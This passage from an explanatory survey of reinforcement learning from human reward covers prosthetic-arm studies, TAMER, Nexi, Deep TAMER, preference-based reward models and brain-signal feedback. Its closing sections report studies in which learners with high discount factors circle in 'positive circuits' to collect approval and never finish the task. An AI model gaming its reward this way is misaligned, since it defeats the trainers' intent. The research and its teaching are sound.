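Mathewson and Pilarski (2017), in *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback*, repeated the task with 13 people and a simulated Nao. Each person did it three ways, in random order: giving muscle signals only, giving feedback only (with simulated muscle signals), and giving both. Each run had 10,400 steps and lasted a little over five minutes. In all three, the learner also received a programmed reward on every step, so this was not a test of human reward alone.

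The final error did not differ significantly between the three conditions. A difference was unlikely because the programmed reward was enough for the learner to succeed even when people gave no feedback. The quality of the muscle signals did not differ significantly either, although several participants said they found it difficult to concentrate on both jobs.

The researchers mention in their summary that people tended to give less feedback when they also had to use their muscles, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the robot's arm began to move to a new position, people took about two thirds of a second to adjust their wrists, and they gave noticeably less feedback during that time. The learner therefore received the least guidance when the arm had to move. Some participants gave more than 400 signals in a run, or over one a second, and others gave far fewer.

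These results suggest that a wearer could probably use the arm and judge it at the same time, at least in a simple task with one joint. They do not show that her judgement alone would be enough to train it. Pilarski and colleagues imagine approval as the first stage of a longer process. The arm would learn to predict approval from the wearer's face, posture and tone of voice, so she would no longer have to press keys. She would then use this predicted approval to teach it simple commands.

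### Ten people score a paralysed arm

When a spinal injury paralyses a person's arm, the brain can no longer control the arm's muscles. *Functional electrical stimulation* can still make them contract by passing a current through them or their nerves. A controller has to set the strength of stimulation for each muscle, and the right strength varies from person to person and changes as muscles tire or grow stronger.

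Jagodnik, Thomas and colleagues (2017), in *Training an Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Controller for Arm Movement Using Human-Generated Rewards*, tested human reward on this problem in simulation. Their model arm had two joints and six muscles, and slid across a tabletop. They halved the strength of the three muscles that bend the joints, to imitate the wasting that follows paralysis. Every 20 milliseconds, the learner set a stimulation level between 0 and 1 for each muscle.

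Ten adults without neurological impairments watched the arm reach for a target. Each reach lasted two seconds and was followed by a four-second pause for scoring it from −2 (very poor) to +2 (very good), so it was clear which reach each score referred to. Each person scored 500 reaches in each of five sessions of about an hour, for a total of 2,500 per person. The researchers suggested some scoring criteria, but people could use their own.

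The scores made up only part of the reward. At every step, the learner also received a programmed penalty for distance from the target and for muscle effort. At the end of a reach, the algorithm multiplied the person's score by 20 and added it to that penalty. The learner began as a copy of a conventional controller, which calculates the stimulation from the joints' speeds and their distance from the target angles. In *Human-Like Rewards to Train a Reinforcement Learning Controller for Planar Arm Movement*, Jagodnik, Thomas and colleagues (2016) explain that this kind of learner had done poorly when it started from scratch.

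For comparison, the researchers trained ten more learners with scores from a program. The program gave high scores when the hand stopped at the target without going too far past it. All the trained learners then attempted 500 new reaches.

| | Successful reaches | Average time to settle at the target | Average overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with people's scores | 98.3% | 1.01 s | 12.8 cm |
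| Trained with a program's scores | 99.2% | 0.95 s | 11.6 cm |
| Conventional controller | 43.0% | 1.36 s | 12.9 cm |

The gap between 43 and 98 per cent overstates what people contributed, because the learners could adapt to the weakened muscles and the conventional controller could not. A fairer comparison is with learners that received only the programmed penalty. Learners with human scores succeeded significantly more often than those learners in the last 100 reaches of training. The earlier study, which used computer-generated scores, suggests how large the effect could be. After 4,000 reaches, learners with those scores succeeded 94 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for learners with the penalty alone.

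The program's small advantage over people is statistically significant, but the program had been designed around staying on target and avoiding overshoot, two of the three things the researchers measured. People could base their rewards on anything they liked. One reason for wanting human reward was that people can tell whether a movement looks natural, which is very hard to program. Neither study measured how natural the movements were, so this possible advantage remains untested.

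Jagodnik and colleagues also checked how consistent people were by having every participant score the same video of 50 reaches at the beginning and end of each session. People whose scores varied more from one viewing to the next did not train worse learners (the correlation was 0.03). The researchers conclude that their learner is not sensitive to inconsistency. This is weak evidence against the warning in the 2011 prosthesis study, because there were only ten participants, nearly all of their learners ended up close to perfect, and the programmed penalty gave every learner a steady signal that did not depend on the person.

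Eight of the ten people gave more positive scores than negative ones, as most of Sophie's players had done. People's average scores were a poor measure of progress, as with Cobot. They rose only a little as the arm improved, while the program's scores rose steadily, and three people became more negative over the five sessions.

The researchers recommend training a controller with a program's scores first and then letting the paralysed user refine it, but they had not yet tried this with a paralysed person. Crowder, Abreu and Kirsch later trained a controller for a similar simulated arm with computer-calculated rewards (*Hindsight Experience Replay Improves Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). Kirsch had worked on both of the earlier studies.

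Freitag and colleagues likewise took the reward for their myoelectric controller from a computer game. Their 15 participants made finger movements in time with the game, which gave +1 when the controller recognised a movement correctly and −1 when it did not. Training with these rewards roughly doubled the controller's accuracy in the game and improved the results of a separate movement test by 39 per cent. Nobody had to press a key, because the game had prompted each movement and could check the controller's output against it. The game could not have provided rewards for a task such as zipping up a backpack, because only the wearer knows when she is trying to do that.

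## TAMER: predicting a trainer's approval instead of adding it up

Cobot, Sophie, the Nao and the simulated arm all learned by adding up a person's rewards over time, as a standard algorithm does with programmed reward. In *TAMER* ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), Knox and Stone (2008) instead proposed using the person's rewards to fit a *reward model*, a function that predicts how much the trainer would approve of each possible action. The learner takes the action with the highest prediction and receives no programmed reward.

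### Why the learner need not look ahead

In checkers, a programmed reward may stay at 0 until somebody wins, and a standard algorithm has to work out which earlier moves led to the result. A person watching the game can disapprove of a bad move straight away, even if it loses no pieces, because she can see where it leads. Knox and colleagues use this example in their design principles to argue that approval is already a judgement of an action's long-term value. Its only delay is the moment people need to react.

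If a trainer's approval already takes an action's future effects into account, a learner that adds up future approval counts those effects twice. Suppose an action leaves a robot in the same state, and the trainer gives it +1 every time. A Q-learner with a discount factor γ of 0.75 adds up all the discounted approval it expects from then on, so its estimate rises towards 1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + …, which is 4. TAMER's prediction for the same action rises towards 1, the approval the trainer gives each time. TAMER is fully myopic, meaning its discount factor is 0. Knox and Stone later tested this choice against other values.

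This choice makes more work for the trainer. Knox and colleagues give an example in their paper on the robot Nexi, in which a robot has to turn left at a certain corner. A myopic learner needs approval for the turn itself, whereas one that looks ahead could learn the turn from approval at the destination.

The premise also requires a trainer who pays attention, understands the consequences of each action and judges only what has just happened. Knox and Stone did not test these assumptions separately. They even expected trainers to raise their standards as the learner improved, a problem that a later method, COACH, addresses.

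### Sharing out one press of the button

A trainer who watches several actions a second can't respond to one before the next begins. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, therefore divide each signal among the recent actions that the trainer may have had in mind. They assume that it refers to a single action, and give each action credit equal to the probability that it was the one:

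credit = ∫ f(x) dx

Here f(x) is the probability density of a response x seconds after the event. The integral runs from the time since the action ended to the time since it began. Knox and Stone took the general shape of f from a 1984 study by William Hockley, who measured how long people took to search a display and press a button. Hardly anyone responded in less than 0.2 seconds.

In practice, the distribution of delays was often flat. With a window from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, every delay in that range is equally likely, and f is 1/0.6, or about 1.67. Suppose each action lasts 0.3 seconds, and the trainer presses the approval button 0.1 seconds after action D begins.

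| Action | Seconds before the press | Time inside the window | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 to 0.7 | 0.1 s | 0.17 |
| B | 0.7 to 0.4 | 0.3 s | 0.50 |
| C | 0.4 to 0.1 | 0.2 s | 0.33 |
| D | 0.1 to 0 | None | 0 |

The credits add up to 1. Action D gets none, because the trainer has had no time to judge it.

If the trainer presses again 0.3 seconds later, the window has moved on by one action. The version that Knox and colleagues used on Nexi adds each action's shares from both presses, giving A a total of 0.17, B 0.67, C 0.83 and D 0.33. A single press leaves some doubt about which action the trainer meant, but regular feedback reduces that doubt.

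### Fitting the model and choosing an action

The simplest reward model is a weighted sum of features, much like Cobot's scores:

Ĥ(s, a) = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

Ĥ(s, a) is the predicted approval for action a in state s. After receiving a reward h, the learner corrects each weight in proportion to the error:

w ← w + α (h − Ĥ) f

When one press is credited to several actions, the 2009 version averages their features, weighted by credit, and uses the averages in place of f in both formulas.

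In Tetris, where the player stacks falling pieces and clears a row by filling it, the features describe how a piece changes the board. Suppose all weights are 0 and α is 0.01, and the trainer gives −1 to a placement that leaves one hole and raises the tallest column by two rows. If we ignore the other features, the weight for holes becomes −0.01 and the weight for the tallest column becomes −0.02. The model now predicts −0.03 for a placement that leaves three holes without raising that column, even if the trainer has never seen such a placement. A Q-table would record the disapproval only for that action on that exact board.

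The predictions only have to rank the best action first in each state, even if they don't match the trainer's numbers. Knox and colleagues also tried predicting approval from the state alone, and found no appreciable learning. They suggest that learning this way would require the trainer to rank every state correctly, which is much harder than showing which action is best in a given state.

The first versions of TAMER left the model unchanged when the trainer gave no feedback, because she might be satisfied or might have stopped watching. A trained learner could therefore keep working after she had left. The Nao, by contrast, slowly lost what it had learned when its trainer gave no feedback.

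TAMER then takes the action with the highest predicted approval. It usually makes no random choices and relies on the trainer's disapproval to make it try other actions, as the Nao mostly did. This works less well if the trainer doesn't know that a better action exists. She may keep approving of a decent one, and the learner will never show her the better one.

In the *Supplemental site* to their 2009 paper, Knox and Stone explain how to convert Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, into TAMER. The programmer sets the discount factor to 0, replaces the programmed reward with the person's, skips the update when the person gives no feedback, removes eligibility traces and random action choices, and considers lowering the learning rate. If the agent acts more than about once a second, the programmer also needs to add the delay window. These code changes are small, and TAMER differs from earlier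 methods mainly in how it interprets approval.

### Tetris: a quick start and a low ceiling

Knox and Stone first tested TAMER on a Tetris board 10 squares wide and 20 high. For each piece, the learner chose a final position from a list, and a separate routine moved the piece there. The trainer had until the next piece landed to judge the last placement, so this version didn't need a delay window. Pressing a key several times made the feedback stronger.

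Five of the nine trainers knew a lot about artificial intelligence, and the other four had no background in computer science. To motivate the AI group, Knox and Stone offered the best trainer a choice of Russian vodka or a dinner, and their invitation predicted that the competitors from outside computer science "probably can't put up a fight". Knox and Stone did not explain the algorithm to the trainers. They did advise them to disapprove more often if the learner never did what they wanted, and then to reward the right action heavily when it appeared. They allowed trainers about 15 minutes for the recorded session, after practice.

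By the third game, the learners were clearing an average of 66 lines. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for learners that used programmed reward.

| Learner | Lines cleared in game 3 | Best average | Games needed for the best average |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 66 | 66 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | About 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy method | About 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
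| Genetic algorithm | About 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

TAMER was far ahead after three games, but the best learner trained on a programmed reward eventually cleared nearly 9,000 times as many lines. Knox and Stone suggest two reasons for TAMER's lower final performance. One is that TAMER adjusts its weights a little after each signal, a method that had also limited other Tetris learners. The other is that a weighted sum of these features may be good enough to describe an excellent policy but not to predict a person's approval.

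The trainers also gave much less feedback after the third game, and most had stopped by the end of the fifth because they didn't think they could improve the learner any further. At least for this game, that explains why feedback declined, which Cobot's logs didn't show.

The learners trained by people without a technical background also improved, which is encouraging for the hope that non-experts can teach this way. With four people in one group and five in the other, the groups were too small to show which taught better, and Knox and Stone draw no conclusion about it.

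### Mountain car: when actions come too fast to judge

In the second test, mountain car, a simulated car sits in a valley between two steep hills. Its engine is too weak to drive straight up to the goal, so the car has to roll back and forth to build up speed. The car chose an action about every 0.15 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to judge each one. Knox and Stone divided the credit for each key press among the three or four actions that fell 0.2 to 0.6 seconds before it.

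Nineteen people each trained the car in three runs of up to 20 trips to the goal. Knox and Stone treated the first run as practice and compared the other two with Sarsa, which received a programmed reward of −1 per step. They had tuned one version of Sarsa to do well over 3 trips and another to do well over 20.

On average, the cars trained by people beat the first version of Sarsa throughout and the second for the first five trips, after which they and the second were about equal. They also took less total time over the 20 trips than either version. The five best trainers' cars beat both versions, while the five worst trainers' cars did somewhat worse than the version tuned for 20 trips. The four trainers without a computer science background did as well as the other fifteen, or slightly better.

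These comparisons count attempts but leave out other effort. The trainers had a practice run, and the instructions also told the AI students and researchers among them to drive the car themselves until they knew a nearly perfect route. Knox and Stone, for their part, tried at least fifty rounds of settings for each version of Sarsa. They conclude that TAMER reaches a good policy after very few attempts, but that a well-tuned learner with programmed reward can do better in the end. They went on to combine the trainer's feedback with programmed reward. Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2015) report in *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* that this combination can work better than either signal alone.

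Trainers in both tasks had instructions not to give feedback on anything that had not happened yet. This kept out the kind of advice that had confused Sophie. Disapproval can also be about the future. In an example from Knox and colleagues, an owner shouts "No!" at a dog that is staring at a cupcake. She doesn't mind the staring but wants to stop the dog from eating the cupcake.

### Nexi: five behaviours from one trainer

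In 2013, Knox and colleagues reported the first use of TAMER on a physical robot. The robot, Nexi, was built for research on how people and robots interact. It moved on two powered wheels and could turn left, turn right, move forward or stay still. Motion-capture cameras on the walls tracked an object that the trainer carried around the room. The reward model used only the object's distance and direction from the robot. The trainer gave feedback with a presentation remote, pressing one button for +1 and another for −1. Other buttons switched learning on and off or stopped the robot for safety.

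Nexi's reward model predicted approval for an action from the rewards the robot had received for it in similar situations. If it had ten examples of moving forward, it would average the rewards of the three closest to the present situation. The algorithm also moved the rewards of more distant examples closer to 0. Otherwise, a single early punishment for moving forward could have stopped Nexi from trying it anywhere.

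| Behaviour | What the trainer wanted | Minutes with learning on | Whole session, in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to | Drive up to the object and stop | 27.3 | 38.5 |
| Keep conversational distance | Stop about two feet from the object | 9.5 | 11.4 |
| Look away | Turn until it faces away from the object | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| Toy tantrum | Turn from side to side unless the object is in front | 4.7 | 6.9 |
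| Magnetic control | Move away when the object is behind it | 7.3 | 16.4 |

Each action lasted 1.5 or 2.5 seconds, so the tantrum took about 110 to 190 actions to learn, similar to the 135 the Nao needed for its simpler sorting task without guidance. The algorithm was the same for all five behaviours, and only the trainer's feedback and the way he moved the object changed. "Go to" came first and took longest, but we can't rank the tasks' difficulty by these times. When the trainer taught the other four, he had half a day more practice and a better strategy, and the researchers had fixed a serious fault.

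That fault was the most common reason for failed sessions. When the trainer moved the object out of the cameras' range, the robot kept acting as if it were still in its last known position. The trainer disapproved when Nexi turned the wrong way, but the learner recorded the disapproval against a turn that was correct for the old position. After adding an alarm that sounded whenever the cameras lost the object, the researchers taught the remaining four behaviours in four consecutive sessions.

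Nexi also took a moment to change direction, so the trainer could not always tell when one action had ended and the next had begun. Suppose the algorithm switches from a left turn to a right turn, but the robot is still visibly turning left half a second later. If the trainer then disapproves of the left turn, the 0.2 to 0.8 second window assigns half of the disapproval to the right turn. The researchers made each action long enough for the trainer to see it clearly, and made turns a second longer than the other actions.

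Knox, the first author, was the only trainer, so all of Nexi's reward came from the person who had designed the algorithm. The paper doesn't compare the finished behaviours with any standard of performance or report how many sessions failed. It does show that one person could teach a robot several behaviours by changing only his feedback. The failures are at least as useful to anyone designing for the public, because they happened to someone who knew exactly how the system worked. A layperson would probably have been slower to suspect that the cameras had lost the object.

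### Keeping trainers engaged

Since most Tetris trainers had stopped after a few games, Li and colleagues looked for ways to keep people training. They put a Tetris learner online and let people train it as often as they liked for seven days. Of the 70 people they recruited, 51 provided usable data. The recruits came from more than ten countries, and at least eight could not program.

One group used the ordinary screen. A second group also saw a bar chart of how many lines the learner had cleared in each game. For the third group, the chart showed the learner's uncertainty about its current action, which the researchers calculated as

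U = 0.55d₁ + 0.30d₂ + 0.15d₃

where d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the distances from the present board to the three most similar boards on which the trainer had already given feedback.

| Compared with the ordinary screen | Performance chart | Uncertainty chart |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent training | 2.2 times more | 1.3 times more |
| Key presses | 1.7 times more | 3.9 times more |
| Lines per game after training (ordinary screen: 927) | 1,242 | 645 |

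Both charts made people train longer and give more feedback, but the group that gave the most feedback produced the worst players. Li and colleagues think these trainers were trying to lower the uncertainty bar on their chart rather than improve the learner's play. This was easy to do because any feedback on an unfamiliar board, right or wrong, reduces the calculated uncertainty for similar boards.

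The explanation is plausible, and a simulation supported it, but the differences in final performance were not statistically significant (p = 0.27 for the performance chart and 0.24 for the uncertainty chart). The study is good evidence that a chart changes how much people train, but only weak evidence that the performance chart makes them train better, although its summary presents this as a finding. Even the ordinary group did far better than the 2008 trainers, perhaps because its learner used 46 features instead of 22 and people had a week to train it.

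### 561 visitors to a science museum

In *A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward*, Li, Hung and Whiteson (2015) had 561 visitors to the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam use TAMER to train a learner to play Infinite Mario, a version of the Mario video game. The visitors were aged 6 to 72, and 352 were children. The researchers don't report the visitors' programming experience, but of all these studies, this one has the sample closest to the general public.

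All visitors pressed keys to reward or punish the learner's last action, and saw a chart of its performance. Some also saw the scores of family members or friends who were training in the same room. Li and colleagues told some of the visitors who saw these scores, and some of those who didn't, to use facial expressions as well, which made four groups. But the learner received only the key presses.

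Li and colleagues report that the learner learned to play from both adults' and children's feedback. Visitors who could see other people's scores gave more feedback, but the difference was borderline significant among those not told to use their faces (p = 0.05) and not significant among those who were (p = 0.15). Visitors who could see other people's scores also trained learners that finished with slightly higher scores, while visitors told to use their faces trained slightly worse learners. None of these differences between learners was significant (p-values between 0.2 and 0.3).

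In the Tetris study, small groups could have hidden a real effect. This study had more than ten times as many people, so that explanation is less convincing here. If competition does help people train a better player, the benefit was probably small in this setting.

*Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* describes how the researchers afterwards trained a neural network to predict from a visitor's face whether the feedback was positive or negative. Its predictions were more accurate for visitors who had been told to use their faces, and for those who were competing. The paper also reports a simulation in which a learner improved using only these predictions. This suggests that facial expressions could replace the buttons, but no visitor trained Mario by smiling and frowning. People who know that a computer is watching their expressions may also exaggerate them, so the network could be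 less accurate for someone using a robot at home.

### Deep TAMER: learning from the screen

The early TAMER learners relied on a few features that their designers had chosen. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, replaced the weighted sum of those features with a deep neural network, which can learn useful features from raw images. They tested it on the Atari game Bowling, where the learner's state was the last two screen images, 51,200 numbers in all.

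Fifteen minutes of human feedback is too little to train a large network from scratch, so the researchers first trained the part that processes images, using screens from random play. It learned to compress each state into 100 numbers from which another network could reconstruct the images. This step needed no reward, so the trainer's feedback was still the learner's only guide to good play. The feedback then had to train only a small network that predicted approval from those 100 numbers.

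The learner also used each signal many times. Trainers gave feedback about once every 25 steps, but the learner stored it all and trained on a sample from the store every 10 steps. Its delay window was much wider than Nexi's, from 0.2 to 4 seconds. Instead of dividing the reward, the algorithm applied the full reward h to each recent action and weighted the error by the probability w that the trainer had meant that action:

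loss = w × (Ĥ(s, a) − h)²

Nine people each played two games, practised for 10 minutes, and then trained the learner for 15 minutes. All nine learners did at least as well as their trainers, and six did better. On average, the learners overtook the trainers after 7 minutes and a professional games tester after 15. Five other people used the original TAMER on the same images, and their learners did not learn a useful policy.

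The best learners of the time that used a programmed reward scored 35 to 70 out of 270 at Bowling after days of training. The game suits human trainers particularly well because it gives points only after the ball reaches the pins, whereas a person can approve of a good aim straight away. Warnell and colleagues chose it partly because other learners did badly on it, so the result doesn't show that people would have the same advantage in other games. They also don't say how much the nine trainers knew about machine learning.

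### From scores to comparisons

Warnell and colleagues contrast Deep TAMER with a method that learns from comparisons, which Paul Christiano and others published in the same year. That learner fits a reward model to people's choices between short clips of behaviour, then practises for about 10 million steps in a simulator to maximise the predicted reward. Deep TAMER needs no simulator while it learns and runs on an ordinary laptop, but a person has to watch the learner and respond in real time.

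Language model developers later used the same idea of fitting a reward model to human judgements, mostly by asking people which of two answers they prefer. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, so people do not have to judge every answer.

According to *CueLearner* (2025), one reason to use comparisons is that people find it easier to say which of two things is better than to give either one an absolute score. However, fitting a reliable model can still take many judgements, as it can with scores.

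GUIDE, a more recent system, fits a reward model while a person is giving scores and uses it to continue training after the person has left. Because people's standards shift during a session, *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) trains that model on comparisons between moments close together in time instead of on the absolute scores. Suppose a trainer gives a good move 0.8 and a poor one 0.5. Half an hour later, she has become stricter and gives moves of the same quality 0.5 and 0.2. The absolute scores make the early poor move look as good as the late good one, but comparisons within each short period rank the good move higher both times.

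*Pref-GUIDE* also combines the reward models of many people into a consensus, whereas Cobot kept a separate policy for every user. A consensus makes sense when everyone wants the learner to win the same game, because it reduces the effect of individual mistakes. It would be a poor way to train a household robot if the people living there wanted different things.

TAMER is still a standard reference point in this research. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies TAMER and Deep TAMER as methods that replace the task's reward with predicted approval. It describes the main theoretical contribution of this family of methods as recognizing that human feedback differs from ordinary reward.

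### Reading approval from the brain

Some researchers want to do without buttons and deliberate expressions. When people notice a mistake, their brains produce a characteristic electrical response, an *error-related potential*, which electrodes on the scalp can detect. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) notes that this signal is automatic, so a person can give feedback without interrupting what she is doing. The signal might also continue after a trainer would have stopped pressing buttons, which would help with the lack of feedback that affected Cobot.

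Earlier systems mostly reduced the signal to a yes-or-no answer, so they would treat a response that was 60 per cent likely to indicate an error the same as one that was 95 per cent likely to. Many also had to be recalibrated for every user, which makes them less practical for the public than a button.

*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) tested error-related brain signals on a robot arm with seven joints, which had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. The arm learned faster when the signals were added to a sparse programmed reward than with that reward alone, and it sometimes reached a higher success rate. Because the arm always had a programmed reward, the experiment doesn't show that a person could train it with brain signals alone.

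Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, used a headband that shines infrared light into the front of the brain to measure changes in blood flow. This method tolerates movement better than electrodes do. Their 25 participants, aged 19 to 27, watched or controlled a robot arm, a lunar lander and the game Flappy Bird. In the watching sessions, the software made the player perform badly at certain points. The researchers then tried to tell from the brain recordings how well the player was doing.

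Their programs achieved an average F1 score of 67 per cent for distinguishing good performance from bad, and 46 per cent with three levels of performance. F1 combines the share of predictions for a category that are correct with the share of its cases that the program finds. If the categories were equally common, random guessing would score about 50 and 33 per cent. A small amount of data from the person in question improved programs trained on other people. The researchers have not yet used these predictions to train a learner.

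They would also face a longer delay than TAMER's designers did. Blood flow takes 5 to 7 seconds to reflect what a person has seen, and a robot acting at Nexi's pace would take two to five more actions in that time. A delay window could still assign the credit, but it would have to start several seconds back, and the learner would repeat a mistake for at least that long before it received any disapproval.

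## Why maximising a trainer's approval can ruin the task

Nearly all the learners described so far gave little weight to future reward. Knox and Stone (2012) were the first to notice this, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. Some of the published papers left out the discount factor, which sets that weight, so Knox and Stone had to email the researchers to ask for three of the values.

The table converts each discount factor γ into a number of steps. A learner that receives a reward of 1 on every step forever has a return of 1/(1 − γ). When γ is 0.75, the return is 4, so the learner in effect counts about four steps of reward.

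| System | γ | 1/(1 − γ) | What that covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 0 | 1 | The present action |
| Cobot | 0.7 | 3.3 | About three remarks |
| Sophie | 0.75 | 4 | Four actions of a 28-action recipe |
| Nao | 0.75 | 4 | The shortest way to sort one object |
| The two voice-trained robots in Mexico | 0.9 | 10 | Ten actions |
| Simulated prosthetic arm | 0.99 | 100 | Half a second |

The prosthetic arm is less of an exception than it looks, because its rewards were discounted by a factor of 0.99 at each step, and it took 200 steps a second. A reward one second ahead therefore counted for only 0.99²⁰⁰, or 0.134, of its value.

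Knox and Stone suspected these low values had a common cause. They argued that a learner that looks further ahead can collect more approval while doing the task worse.

### How circling can earn more than finishing

Suppose a trainer is teaching a robot to walk to a goal 19 steps away. She gives +1 for every step towards the goal and nothing for a step back. If the robot walks straight to the goal, it earns 1 a step, but only for 19 steps, because the task then ends. If it keeps stepping forward and back, it earns an average of 0.5 a step for as long as it continues. Knox and Stone call a loop like this, in which approval outweighs disapproval, a *positive circuit*.

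To keep the arithmetic simple, the table uses a reward of exactly 0.5 for every step of circling. Circling then has a return of 0.5/(1 − γ), and the direct walk has a return of (1 − γ¹⁹)/(1 − γ).

| γ | Circling forever | Walking to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 8.6 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 17.4 |
| 1 | Infinite | 19 |

Circling becomes the better choice when γ rises above about 0.96. Although the trainer wanted something else, a robot that circles when γ is 0.99 has learned correctly, in the sense that no other available behaviour has a higher return.

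These figures are for a robot at the start. As it approaches the goal, finishing becomes less rewarding relative to circling. One step away, finishing earns a single reward, while circling is still worth 0.5/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.7, the trainer must give more than about 1.7 for the last step, which takes two key presses if each counts as 1. With γ at 0.99, she would need more than 50 presses, and with γ at 1, no number would be enough.

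She could also break the loop by punishing each step back as heavily as she rewards each step forward. But she would have to do this for every loop the robot could find, and people tend to praise more than they blame, as Sophie's players did. Knox and Stone checked the records of 27 people who had trained TAMER to play Tetris and 19 who had trained it on mountain car. Of these 46 trainers, 45 gave more positive reward than negative, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose learners could not clear ten lines a game gave more praise than blame.

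### Nineteen old reward models

Knox and Stone first tested their idea on feedback already collected from the 19 mountain-car trainers. They fitted a TAMER reward model to each person's feedback, then trained a version of Sarsa with the predicted approval as its only reward, using 15 different discount factors. Each learner made 4,000 trips, and each trip ended at the hilltop or after 400 steps.

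With γ at 1, the car never reached the top in the last 500 trips under any of the 19 reward models. With γ at 0.99, it never reached the top under 18 of them. Yet under every model, the car received more predicted approval per trip at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. Knox and Stone watched five of the cars that had learned with γ at 1, and all five were driving in loops. The cars had driven well at first, for varying lengths of time, and then failed suddenly, presumably when they discovered a loop that earned predicted approval.

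This design has the advantage that each person's reward stays the same while only the discount factor changes. But all 19 people had been training a myopic learner. If the car had been looking ahead, it would have behaved differently, and they might have rewarded it differently.

### Forty-two people and a thirsty robot

For the next test, Knox and Stone had people train learners that already used the discount factor under study. They recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, to teach a simulated robot frog, Kermitbot, to find water in a maze of 30 cells. The shortest route took 19 steps of 0.8 seconds each. The workers pressed one key to give +1 and another to give −1. Before the real session, they watched instruction videos, steered the robot to the water themselves, and had a practice session. The real session ended when the robot had reached the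 water five times or taken 300 steps (four minutes).

All of the reward came from the trainers. Knox and Stone do not report whether the trainers could program, but they recruited them from the general public through a job site, which makes this a better sample of laypeople than most in this field. The trainers had no information about the algorithm, and those whose robots were in the better half earned 25 per cent more.

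A slow learner might fail for reasons unrelated to its discount factor. To avoid this, Knox and Stone used an algorithm that they later named VI-TAMER, which runs two processes at once. One is TAMER, which keeps updating its prediction Ĥ(s, a) of the trainer's approval. The other is *value iteration*, a standard method that computes the return from every state. It repeatedly goes through all the cells of the maze and applies

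V(s) ← max [ Ĥ(s, a) + γV(s′) ]

where V(s) is the estimated return from cell s, s′ is the cell to which action a leads, and the maximum is over the four directions. If the best move from a cell has a predicted approval of 0.8 and leads to a cell worth 10, the cell's value with γ at 0.99 becomes 0.8 + 9.9, or 10.7. The robot always takes the move with the highest total.

The algorithm made about 40 passes through the maze during every step, so the robot responded to new feedback within a few steps at most. This required the robot to have a map from the start showing where each move would lead, so it only had to learn what the trainer approved of. If such a learner went wrong, the cause was the objective it was maximising.

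Knox and Stone chart the success rates without printing the numbers, so the table gives the counts that match their statistical tests, which compared each group with the myopic one. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the discount factor had no effect.

| γ | Trainers | Robots that reached the water all five times | p, compared with γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
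| 0 | 10 | 10 | – |
| 0.7 | 8 | 7 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 | 0.03 |
| 0.99 | 7 | Not stated | Not stated |
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 0.0006 |

Performance got steadily worse as γ rose. The groups are small, but the difference between the extremes is far too large to be due to chance.

After the sessions, Knox and Stone searched each person's reward model for loops that brought more approval than disapproval, and found at least one in 35 of the 42 models (83.3 per cent). Their later summaries give 66.7 and 86.6 per cent instead. The lower figure is also the share of trainers who gave mostly positive reward, so they may have confused the two. The seven models without such a loop all came from groups with γ at 0.7 or above. All ten models in the myopic group therefore contained one, but all ten robots still reached the water every time, because a myopic learner does not add up the future reward it would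 get from repeating the loop.

### Could trainers adapt?

Some of these trainers changed how they rewarded the learner when they saw that it wasn't working. Everyone in the myopic group gave more positive reward than negative, while most people in the groups with γ at 0.99 or 1 gave more negative than positive. One trainer in the γ = 0.9 group reported little response to rewards and wrote that "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked."

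This kind of adaptation helped. In every group, the trainers whose robots never reached the water had a higher ratio of praise to blame than any trainer whose robot did. The cutoff ratio fell as γ rose, so trainers had to be harsher with robots that gave more weight to future reward. But harshness was not always enough, since half of the trainers who gave mostly negative reward still created a circuit.

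The trainers had only minutes to discover all this. More of them might have succeeded with longer practice, or if someone had told them to punish every wasted step. Knox and Stone accept that instruction can change how people train, but think it may be very unnatural for people to give reward without creating any loop that yields net positive reward. They prefer to fit the algorithm to people's habits, which makes sense if the aim is a robot that anyone can teach.

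Psychologists have since found the same habit in a different setting. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), Ho, Littman and colleagues asked 39 people to teach virtual dogs to walk along a garden path to a house without stepping on the flowerbeds. Each person saw 24 separate moves, covering every possible step, and responded to each on a scale from an uncomfortable shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). The researchers added up each person's responses along a six-step loop that follows the path and returns to the start through the garden. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 people and averaged 1.20.

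Almost half of the participants (17) rewarded a dog for walking along the path away from the house. With such a teacher, a dog that maximises reward could keep collecting it just by walking back and forth. Only one participant gave the pattern of feedback that a reward-maximising learner needs.

In a second experiment, 37 people taught a single dog over eight simulated days. The dog seemed to improve, and on the last day it walked the loop. People gave smaller rewards by then, but the total for the loop was still positive from 24 of them and averaged 0.67. That is about 0.11 a step, so with a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, circling forever would be worth about 11. Going home could earn at most 6, because the walk to the house took no more than six steps and no response could exceed 1.

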